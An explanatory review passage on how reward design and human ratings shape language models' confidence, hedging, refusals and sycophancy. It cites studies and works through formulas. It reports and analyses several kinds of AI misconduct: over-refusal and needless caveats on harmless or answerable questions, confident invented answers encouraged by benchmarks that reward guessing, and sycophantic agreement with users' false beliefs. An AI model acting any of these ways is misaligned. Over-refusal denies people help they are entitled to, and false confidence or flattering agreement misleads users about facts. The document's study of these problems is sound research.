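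A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring probability estimates that gives the best expected result to someone who reports the true probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used one in a method called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model writes an answer and its confidence q, and receives

reward = a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts.

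Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being correct. If the stated confidence is 100%, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, or 0.20 on average. If the stated confidence is 60%, the reward is 0.84 for a correct answer and −0.36 for a wrong one, or 0.36 on average. A reward for correctness alone would average 0.60 in both cases.

In general, if p is the chance of being correct, the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p. The expected reward is then p². Since p² grows with p, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

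Some other proper scoring rules lack this second property. Under the logarithmic rule, an answer with an honest confidence of 60% would score 0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 on average, or about −0.07. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, which would score 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded rule avoids this problem as long as the reward for correctness carries enough weight.

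Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The right-or-wrong reward produced 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. RLCR produced almost the same accuracy, 62.1%, with a calibration error of 0.03. Asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only to 0.34.

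RLCR worked less well on six sets of unfamiliar questions, where its average calibration error was 0.21. That was still much better than the 0.46 from training that rewarded only correctness, but the RLCR-trained model sometimes expressed high confidence in answers that contradicted each other.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this kind of training learns only from confidence values that the model samples. If a model always states 95%, training can't teach it that 60% would have earned a higher reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by using confidence expressed during the model's reasoning as well as in its final answer.

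Human ratings cannot simply replace the software check, because a scoring rule trains the model to predict the correctness label a, even when that label is wrong. In the previous section's example, 30% of assertive answers contained an error, but raters saw an error in only 9% of assertive answers. If raters decided which answers were correct, the scoring rule would train the model to state 91% confidence in answers that were right 70% of the time.

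### Overconfidence without biased raters

Models can become overconfident without any human ratings. On unfamiliar questions, Damani and colleagues' model had a calibration error of 0.40 before reinforcement learning and 0.46 after training with right-or-wrong rewards. Accuracy barely changed, so the extra error came from higher confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on three small models and found the most overconfidence when the reward depended only on correctness. Rewards that included a Brier penalty produced good calibration.

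Right-or-wrong rewards favour overconfidence because a model gets the most reward by always giving the answer most likely to be right. Suppose answer A to a question is right 75% of the time and answer B 25% of the time, and the model cannot tell which case it faces. Giving A with 75% probability would be well calibrated, but training pushes that probability to 100%, while A remains right 75% of the time. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that overconfidence is a structural consequence of such rewards. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) contrasts this with supervised training, which rewards a model for matching how often each answer occurs in the examples.

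*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that, during one common form of reinforcement learning, models became more accurate but their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well.

Some overconfidence is already present before reinforcement learning. Damani and colleagues' starting model was right about 40% of the time on the training task but had a calibration error of 0.53, which implies an average stated confidence of about 93%. Leng and colleagues' supervised models were also highly confident. This overconfidence may come from pretraining or from example answers written without hedges. However, the base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty, so a model can apparently hedge in words and still give inflated percentages.

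A reward model can even learn to penalise hedges from perfect raters. Suppose 80% of answers are correct and raters always know which. A hedge lowers a correct answer's reward by 0.5, because it casts needless doubt, and raises an incorrect answer's reward by 0.5. A reward model that cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones learns the average effect:

0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.3.

The reward model then penalises every hedge by 0.3, even though each rater's judgement was reasonable. Fein and colleagues found that Skywork-Llama-8B penalised hedges almost regardless of whether it could identify the correct answer. This fits the explanation, although biased raters could produce the same result.

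Raters who miss errors make the problem worse. If they notice only half of the incorrect answers and treat the rest as correct, the average penalty for hedging rises to 0.4. Less tolerant raters could offset this penalty if they gave more credit to wrong answers that admitted doubt. If raters caught every error, hedging would have no average effect on reward if it raised a wrong answer's reward by 2 points instead of 0.5. If they noticed only half the errors, the increase would have to be 4.5 points. Harsher raters could therefore reduce overconfidence only if they noticed enough errors and punished confident ones more than hedged ones.

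### Confidence in recent models

Recent models vary considerably in calibration. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested models from six companies on 41 questions about a collection of invented financial documents, asking each question three times. Each model stated its confidence from 0 to 100. When the models received only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol put its confidence at 90 or above for every answer, averaging 98.5, but was right 83% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 97 answers with confidence of at least 90. Its average confidence in those answers was 94.5, and 94.8% of them were right.

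Adding irrelevant documents made the task harder. For answers with a stated confidence of at least 90, the gap between confidence and accuracy was then 17 percentage points for GPT-5.6-sol and about 5 for Fable 5. Across the six models, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80. The automatic grader had rejected some correct answers because of their format, and a provisional regrading reduced the 72% to about 50%. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but confident errors remained common under every scoring method Sánchez tried.

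Research mathematics gives a more extreme example. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to estimate its chance for each. Its average estimate for the 87 conjectures in the main analysis was 62%, but it resolved only nine of them, or 10%.

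The model's estimates still helped identify the more promising problems. It resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. A randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The model had selected the problems itself, which exaggerates overconfidence, because a list of problems that look solvable will include many whose difficulty the model has underestimated. Predicting success before starting also differs from judging a finished answer.

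*TCSAlgBench* (2026) asked models for their confidence while they wrote proofs in theoretical computer science. Calibration errors were 17% to 19% for GPT-5.5 and 4% to 12% for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on the setting. Claude Opus 4.8 had errors of about 2%, but an external verifier accepted only about 2% of its proofs. A model with that acceptance rate could achieve such a low error by giving every proof a 2% chance of being valid, even if it couldn't distinguish valid proofs from invalid ones.

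*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on identifying an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either didn't help predict whether an answer was correct or tended to be higher for wrong answers. The task is narrow, and calibration may differ on ordinary factual questions.

These experiments don't show which training stage made the models overconfident. For mathematics and other checkable tasks, right-or-wrong rewards are at least as plausible a cause as human raters. Raters are more likely to have influenced the models' wording in ordinary conversation. Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A penalty on hedges would encourage this behaviour, but so would a reward that ignores confidence.

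## When training favours answering, hedging or declining

A model that is unsure of a fact can give its best guess, hedge that guess, or decline to answer. Raters with little tolerance for errors may push it towards hedging or declining, depending on how many errors they notice and how they score a reply that contains no answer.

### The threshold for answering

Suppose a user asks when a small railway station opened, and the model's best guess has probability *p* of being right. The rater gives 1 point to any answer that looks right. The rater notices a wrong guess with probability *d*, the detection rate, and then gives it −*L* points. *L* is larger for a rater who is less tolerant of errors. If the model declines to answer, the rater gives it *a* points.

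The chance of a noticed error is (1 − p)d, and each noticed error costs 1 + L points compared with an answer that looks right. The average score of a plain answer is therefore

1 − (1 − p)d(1 + L).

Answering beats declining when this average is greater than a, which means

p > 1 − (1 − a) / (d(1 + L)).

The table gives this threshold when declining earns nothing (a = 0).

| Penalty L | Raters notice every error | Raters notice 60% | Raters notice 30% |
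|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 17% | Answering always pays |
| 3 | 75% | 58% | 17% |
| 9 | 90% | 83% | 67% |

Low tolerance for errors favours caution because the threshold for answering rises with L, the penalty for a noticed error, but missed errors undo much of this effect. When L is 3 and raters notice every error, training favours answering only if the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. When they notice 30% of errors, the threshold falls to 17%, and L would have to rise to about 12 to bring it back to 75%.

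Raters who dislike unanswered questions lower the threshold further. If they give −0.5 points for declining, notice 30% of errors and have an L of 3, the formula gives a threshold of −25%. Probabilities can't be negative, so guessing always scores better on average than declining, even when the model has no basis for its answer.

Training shifts the policy gradually rather than switching it at the threshold. For example, a starting model might answer half the time when its guess has an even chance of being right. With L = 3 and β = 3, training lowers that rate to about 5% if raters notice every error, and raises it to about 77% if they notice 30% of errors.

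This calculation assumes that the policy can distinguish the questions it will probably get right from the others, and that the reward model has learned the average score for each kind. Otherwise, training would push the policy towards answering every question on a topic or declining them all.

### When a hedge pays

The model could also reply that it thinks the station opened in 1868 but isn't sure. Suppose this hedge costs h points when the answer looks right, because it makes the answer less useful, and reduces the penalty for a noticed error from L to L′. Compared with a plain answer, the average gain is

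(1 − p)d(L − L′ + h) − h,

so the hedge pays when

1 − p > h / (d(L − L′ + h)).

In this example, h is 0.2, L is 3, L′ is 1, and declining scores 0. If raters notice every error, the model scores best by declining when its guess is less than 56% likely to be right, hedging between 56% and 91%, and answering plainly above that. If they notice 30% of errors, declining never scores best, and hedging scores higher than answering plainly only when the guess is less than 70% likely to be right. If they notice fewer than about 9%, answering plainly always scores higher than hedging.

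If raters give no credit for the warning, L′ equals L. The condition then becomes 1 − p > 1/d, which is impossible, so hedging never gets more reward than answering plainly, however harsh the raters are. Harshness alone can encourage a model to decline, but it encourages hedging only if raters punish an unflagged error more than a flagged one. Reward models' own bias against hedged wording adds to h.

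A hedge may also prompt raters to check the answer. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers reported a far larger share of the errors in cautious answers than in assertive ones. If a guess has an even chance of being right and raters notice 30% of errors, the plain answer averages 0.40 points and the hedged one 0.53. If the hedge led raters to notice 60% of errors, its average would fall to 0.26, and the model would score lower for admitting doubt even though raters were more forgiving of hedged errors.

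### How people rate a refusal

The formulas don't specify what score people give a reply without an answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* with 599 people in the United States. Each participant read 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, and an AI's reply to each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the replies in advance. The wrong answers were altered versions of the correct ones, about the same length and meant to be believable.

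The researchers assigned participants to one of five groups, each of which saw 18 replies from an AI. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two, and two groups saw four, with the remaining replies split evenly between correct and wrong answers. Where two groups saw the same number of refusals, one saw only a statement that the AI was unable to answer. The other also saw a reason, either that the AI had not found enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

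Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. They also rated the accuracy of each answer, but not of the refusals. The table shows average satisfaction.

| Condition | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | None shown |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
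| Four refusals, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

In every group that saw refusals, people liked correct answers best, then wrong answers, then refusals. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with rare refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With frequent refusals, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Even when refusals were rare and came with a reason, average satisfaction over all 18 replies was lower than in the group that saw no refusals (3.21 compared with 3.38).

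Participants rated the wrong answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones on a five-point scale. But accuracy ratings for all the answers averaged 3.5, so the wrong ones must have averaged about 3.1, slightly above the middle of the scale. Many participants probably believed some of them, so the result doesn't establish that people prefer an answer they know to be wrong to no answer. Their ratings still favour the wrong answer over no answer, and a reward model learns from the ratings.

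If developers used these scores as rewards, guessing would earn more than refusing at any p. Even an answer certain to be wrong would earn about 3 points, over a point more than the best-liked refusals. For guessing to earn more only when p is above 75%, a refusal would have to score about 3.6, nearly as much as a correct answer. Nahar and colleagues warn that RLHF on such preferences could teach a model that guessing earns more than abstaining.

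People with a high need for closure, a preference for definite answers over uncertainty, marked down individual refusals no more than anyone else did. The researchers had expected refusals to bother them more. Participants answered six questions about their need for closure before the experiment, and the gap between answers and refusals was about 1.9 to 2.0 points at every level.

People who scored high on need for closure rated the system that never refused 0.41 points better overall than the systems that did. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated right answers 0.72 points more accurate than wrong ones, compared with 0.93 points for people who scored low. The users who most want an assistant to answer everything may therefore be among the least able to notice when its answers are wrong.

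Across all participants, however, the overall rating of the AI system did not differ significantly between the five conditions, even though people disliked each refusal. Refusals would therefore lower the ratings a developer collected by a lot if users rated each reply, but only a little if they rated the system once at the end of a session. Refusals didn't increase participants' trust in the system either, since they rated its other answers as no more accurate than those of the system that never refused.

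The refusals in this experiment were unusually bare, with no partial answer or suggestion of where to look. Some gave no reason, so a participant could have taken them for company policy rather than a lack of knowledge. The stakes were low, because participants were reading answers to questions they had not asked and lost nothing by believing a wrong one. They also scored each reply separately instead of choosing between a guess and a refusal, and nobody trained a model on the scores.

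Stefan Pasch's analysis of votes on real conversations from the comparison website Arena, cited by Nahar and colleagues, also found that users substantially penalised refusals on ethical grounds. Nahar and colleagues cite work by Zheng and colleagues in which people preferred a refusal with an explanation to a flat one, but preferred full compliance to both. Raters in Hosking and colleagues' study lowered their quality scores more for refusals than for any other fault.

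### Tests that reward guessing

Tests can favour guessing even if people don't dislike refusals. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that such guesses arise in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and survive later training because most tests reward guessing.

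In their argument about pretraining, Kalai and colleagues use a language model to classify statements, counting a statement as valid if the model assigns it more than a certain probability. They prove that a well-calibrated model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate when classifying an even mixture of valid statements and random errors. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to invent answers for at least 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no mistakes.

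Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" when asked about these facts. But an ordinary test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In the formula above, L and a are then both 0 and d is 1, so the threshold is 0 and any chance of being right justifies a guess. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide suggests that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing invented information.

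Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target t in the instructions, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3 and 90% gives 9. These match the thresholds in the earlier table for raters who notice every error. Some school examinations have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues add to this practice by asking developers to tell the model the penalty in advance and to build it into the main benchmarks instead of creating more specialised tests of hallucination.

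Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried the proposal on four models and 4,326 short factual questions in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers after a simple check, in which the model answered twice and declined if the answers disagreed. They scored the results by accuracy, without mentioning a penalty, and by a stated rule that deducted a point for each wrong answer.

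| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Score with stated penalty, no check | Score with stated penalty, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers for every model but lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy scores would have rejected it. Under the stated penalty, the check improved every score. Telling the models about the penalty also raised scores without the check. GPT-5 scored 0.18 when told about the penalty, and 0.05 when the researchers applied the same penalty to answers it had given without being told.

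The models still guessed too often. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. This fits the evidence that current models are overconfident, because a well-calibrated model that followed the rule would not score below zero on average.

In the experiment, the researchers changed the prompts and scoring for finished models, but not the training. It is reasonable to infer that tests shape training, since developers choose data and methods partly by test scores, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much of a model's guessing comes from this. They also acknowledge that their scheme leaves out hedged answers and that real users rarely state a confidence target.

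*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive explanation. It argues that a language model must always produce a next word and has no internal mechanism for withholding output, so incentives can change the style of its output but not the need to produce something. The objection is weak, because "I don't know" is also a sequence of words that a model can produce. Kalai and colleagues' models declined more often as the stated target rose. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper, also argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

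Training experiments also suggest that incentives matter. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning with checkable answers, which corresponds to raising a. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward controlled the trade-off between preserving accuracy and reducing wrong answers. *I-CALM* (2026) instead gives a model incentives to abstain when its confidence is low, without retraining it.

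A model may invent an answer because it can't retrieve the fact or because training rewarded it for answering. The mathematical analysis covers both causes but includes no experiment to separate them, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) proposes separating them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer to either, but the honest reply is different, so what it knows can't fully explain a change in its behaviour.

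Better benchmarks would not remove the pressure to answer that comes from ratings. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's guidance ranks a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. The participants who rated refusals put no answer last. A developer that shared OpenAI's ranking but trained on such ratings would reward the model for giving a wrong answer rather than none, against the developer's own guidance.

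### Needless caveats and refusals

The same formulas can favour too much caution. If errors are obvious enough that raters notice all of them, and L is 9, declining scores higher than guessing whenever the guess is less than 90% likely to be right. The model would then withhold many answers that are 85% likely to be right. That may be sensible for a drug dose, but not for a film recommendation or a line of code that the user can test in seconds.

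Caveats spread even more easily, because a short one barely lowers an answer's score. Suppose a caveat lowers the score by 0.05 points when the answer looks right and cuts the penalty for a noticed error from 9 points to 3. If raters notice every error, adding the caveat raises the expected score whenever the model is less than about 99% sure. The problem is worse when the reward model can't tell safe answers from risky ones. If 5% of medical answers contain an error, a caveat raises the average score by about 0.25 points, and the reward model learns to favour it on every medical answer, including those that are certainly right.

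Instructions to punish harm can have a similar effect on refusals. A user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the model knows the answer. Suppose raters mistake a share k of such harmless answers for harmful ones and give each of those −H points. An answer that is certain to be correct then earns 1 − k(1 + H) on average, so declining pays when

k > (1 − a) / (1 + H).

If the penalty is 9 points and a refusal earns nothing, the model scores higher by refusing when raters wrongly object to more than 10% of good answers. If the instructions also tell raters to give a refusal half a point when they are unsure, that threshold falls to 5%. The reward model may then also penalise answers to other questions that only sound dangerous.

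On several benchmarks, models over-refuse, meaning they decline requests they could safely and correctly answer. Nahar and colleagues cite a task from the HalluLens benchmark in which Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest rate of invented answers on the questions it attempted, but wrongly declined 57% of the answerable ones. They also cite a benchmark on which Qwen2-VL fully refused 23% of harmless prompts. A low rate of wrong answers therefore does not prove good judgement, since a model can achieve it by declining most of the time.

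*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that even the format of a question can make a model decline. The researchers gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite logic problems that asked whether a conclusion was true or false, and every conclusion was one or the other. When they added "Unknown" as an option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on the harder set of problems fell from 62% to 23%. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions had little effect.

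The researchers then removed the "Unknown" option and repeated the problems that the models had declined. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% expected by chance. When asked why they had chosen "Unknown", the models said the problem itself was unanswerable in at least 94.6% of cases. An automatic check of the models' written reasoning found that it had already reached the correct answer in about 41% of the declined cases.

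Some of the caution in these results is warranted. A model that is right 66% of the time should decline to answer if the penalty for a wrong answer is three times the reward for a correct one. "Unknown" can also be a legitimate answer to a logic problem, meaning that the premises don't settle the question. But models abstained almost as often when "Unknown" was replaced with an unrelated word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean". One model's output described using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. A model that abstained based only on its chance of being right would not behave this way, so Ling and colleagues argue that the models have partly learned the outward form of abstaining.

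They found that this tendency emerges during instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and that larger models show less of it. Instruction tuning often combines human-written examples, ratings and automatic rewards, so the result does not show whether raters caused the problem.

Developers' own reports describe both too much caution and too much willingness to answer. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated and flattered markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, but noted "wet blanket" responses as an exception to the improvement. On coding tasks related to cybersecurity, the newer model refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones. Models can avoid this trade-off. A month later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 rejected harmful requests at a high rate and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent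 model. However, some of its answers about reducing harm were longer and more detailed than the company wanted.

Some refusals have causes other than training on ratings. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an account of independent tests of Claude Fable 5, reports that the model refused nearly all of the biology and cybersecurity questions from the testing company Vals AI. It attributes these refusals to Anthropic's protective policies. Raters' tolerance for factual errors had little to do with them, and changing raters' instructions would not remove such refusals.

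### How often current models decline

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not declining to answer. Its questions cover business, law, health, science, the humanities and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In early results from Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, even the best models scored only slightly above zero.

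A year later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score, 54, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. This version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is larger than the scores suggest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy but a lower score, 46. The published figures imply the following shares.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or only partly answered |
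|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini but also gives more than four times as many wrong answers. If declining counts as zero, Fable is more useful when a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct one does good, and Gemini is more useful when the harm is greater. Raters who missed most errors, or who noticed them but hardly minded, would therefore favour Fable's behaviour.

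The questions are deliberately difficult, so neither model would decline this often in ordinary use. The test also doesn't show what caused the difference. It could be ratings, automatic rewards for abstaining, or differences in how well the models detect their own limits.

Successive versions of one company's models can differ in the same way. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1, answering factual questions without looking anything up, declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more wrong answers, but its score for correct answers minus wrong ones was slightly lower. The additional answers must have been right slightly less than half the time, so a user would gain from them only if a correct answer helped more than a wrong one hurt.

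## When the user's own belief decides what counts as an error

Shapira and colleagues illustrate sycophancy with two answers to a user who asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and who adds that they think it can but aren't sure. One answer says the user is basically right and describes the body converting muscle into fat. The other says that muscle cannot turn into fat, although people who eat too little may lose some muscle.

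When a user states a false belief, a rater who knows the facts will mark down an answer that agrees with it, but a rater who shares the belief will mistake the correction for an error and mark that down instead. The second rater's feedback can train the model to repeat the falsehood even if the rater is attentive, honest and strict about errors.

### Why raters may prefer agreement

Raters who don't hold the false belief may still prefer the agreeing answer. Some dislike being corrected and treat contradiction as a fault, even if they half suspect the answer is right. Others like the agreeing answer because it is warmer and more supportive.

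Suppose the two muscle answers would otherwise please raters equally, and each perceived error lowers an answer's score by w points. A rater who dislikes correction counts being contradicted as half an error. A rater who values warmth gives the agreeing answer an extra 0.5 points. The table shows how often each kind of rater would choose the agreeing answer under the Bradley-Terry model.

| Rater | Chooses agreement, w = 1 | Chooses agreement, w = 3 |
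|---|---|---|
| Shares the false belief | 73% | 95% |
| Knows the truth | 27% | 5% |
| Unsure, dislikes correction | 62% | 82% |
| Unsure, values warmth | 62% | 62% |

Mistaken belief and dislike of correction both concern error tolerance, because their effects grow with w. The preference for warmth doesn't depend on w, so it would stay the same even if raters became much stricter or much more lenient about errors. At w = 1, dislike of correction and the preference for warmth produce identical labels, so a developer could not tell them apart from the choices alone.

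Stricter raters make the labels more truthful only on questions where informed raters outnumber mistaken ones. If 30% of raters share the misconception, 20% know the truth and the rest choose at random, the answer that agrees with the misconception wins 52% of comparisons when w is 1 and 55% when w is 3. If 20% share the misconception and 30% know the truth, that answer wins 48% when w is 1 and 45% when w is 3.

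### Early evidence from preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The assistants also repeated users' mistakes about who wrote famous poems, although they could name the right poet when asked directly.

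To see whether human ratings encouraged this, the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' preferences. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which agreed more with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted the crowdworkers' choices correctly 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

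No single feature made raters more than about 6 percentage points more or less likely to prefer an answer. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers. The regression estimates the effect of agreement when the other features are equal, so it doesn't show that raters would choose a false answer that agrees with the user over a true one that disagrees.

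A second experiment tested that choice directly, with 266 common misconceptions. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time, partly because the bare corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time.

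Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so wounded pride can't easily explain why they sometimes preferred the sycophantic answer. More likely, some shared the misconception or found the false answer convincing. They had no internet access, and the researchers had selected each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts using a reward model's scores. The experiment therefore measures how well people without expertise or sources resist an unusually persuasive falsehood.

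Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used best-of-N sampling, generating N answers and keeping the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. This made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and adjusted its feedback more to what users wanted to hear. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so earlier training probably contributed too.

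When the researchers put a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation the reward model was scoring, best-of-N sampling produced less sycophantic answers than it did without the request. The reward model could evidently detect some sycophantic answers that it would otherwise have scored highly.

### When training increases agreement

These mixed results raise the question of when optimisation makes a model more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues answer it for prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Training to the exact optimum changes the frequency of agreement by

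Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z,

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's answers, and Z is the average of exp(βr) over those answers. If the starting model agrees with probability p, the change equals

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among correcting ones.

Suppose the two muscle answers are the only ones, the starting model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer by 60 to 40. The agreeing answer's reward is then higher by ln(60/40) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. If the correction's reward is 0 and β is 3, then m₁ = 1.5³ = 3.375, m₀ = 1, and Z = 0.3 × 3.375 + 0.7 × 1 ≈ 1.71. Training raises the agreement rate by 0.3 × 0.7 × 2.375 / 1.71 ≈ 0.29, from 30% to 59%.

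When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. In the example, β = 0.1 would raise agreement by just under one percentage point.

The next step is to trace the difference in average reward back to the raters. Shapira and colleagues take every pair made up of one agreeing and one correcting answer, find the probability P that raters prefer the agreeing one, and average the log-odds:

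B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)).

B is called the mixed-pair bias statistic. It excludes pairs of two agreeing answers or two corrections, because those pairs don't show which group raters prefer. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model learns them perfectly, B equals the difference in average reward between the two groups. With only two answers and a 60 to 40 preference, B is 0.41.

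B can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons, because a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat the correction by 60 to 40, but the other 10% give such dangerous advice that they lose by 99 to 1. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, yet B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09.

Those penalties do little to prevent sycophancy once training is strong. At β = 3, the dangerous answer almost disappears, but the mildly preferred ones still become more common, and agreement rises from 30% to 57%. Raters who are furious about rare, blatant sycophancy could therefore eliminate it while the model grows more sycophantic overall. Conversely, Shapira and colleagues show that if a few corrections earn exceptionally high rewards, strong training can reduce agreement even though the average reward favours it.

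When choices do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, B must be large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors. If all real and predicted probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, the theorem guarantees a higher average reward for agreement only when B exceeds 0.22, which is a preference of about 56 to 44.

### How often reward models favour agreement

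Shapira and colleagues then measured the difference in average reward on questions from three question-answering benchmarks, TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and AQuA. They added either a user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human preferences, scored the answers.

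The agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the correcting ones on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer. Training on those prompts would push a model towards agreement.

The researchers also checked whether the difference predicted how optimisation would affect sycophancy. They divided the prompts by the sign of the difference and applied best-of-N sampling to answers from a separate model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and decreased on those where correction did.

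The 30% to 40% figure may not carry over to commercial assistants. The largest reward model had about 7 billion parameters, and developers often use much bigger ones. The instructions may also have made answers written to support the user sound more encouraging or assertive, and reward models are known to give higher scores to assertive wording. Some prompts weren't about false beliefs. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

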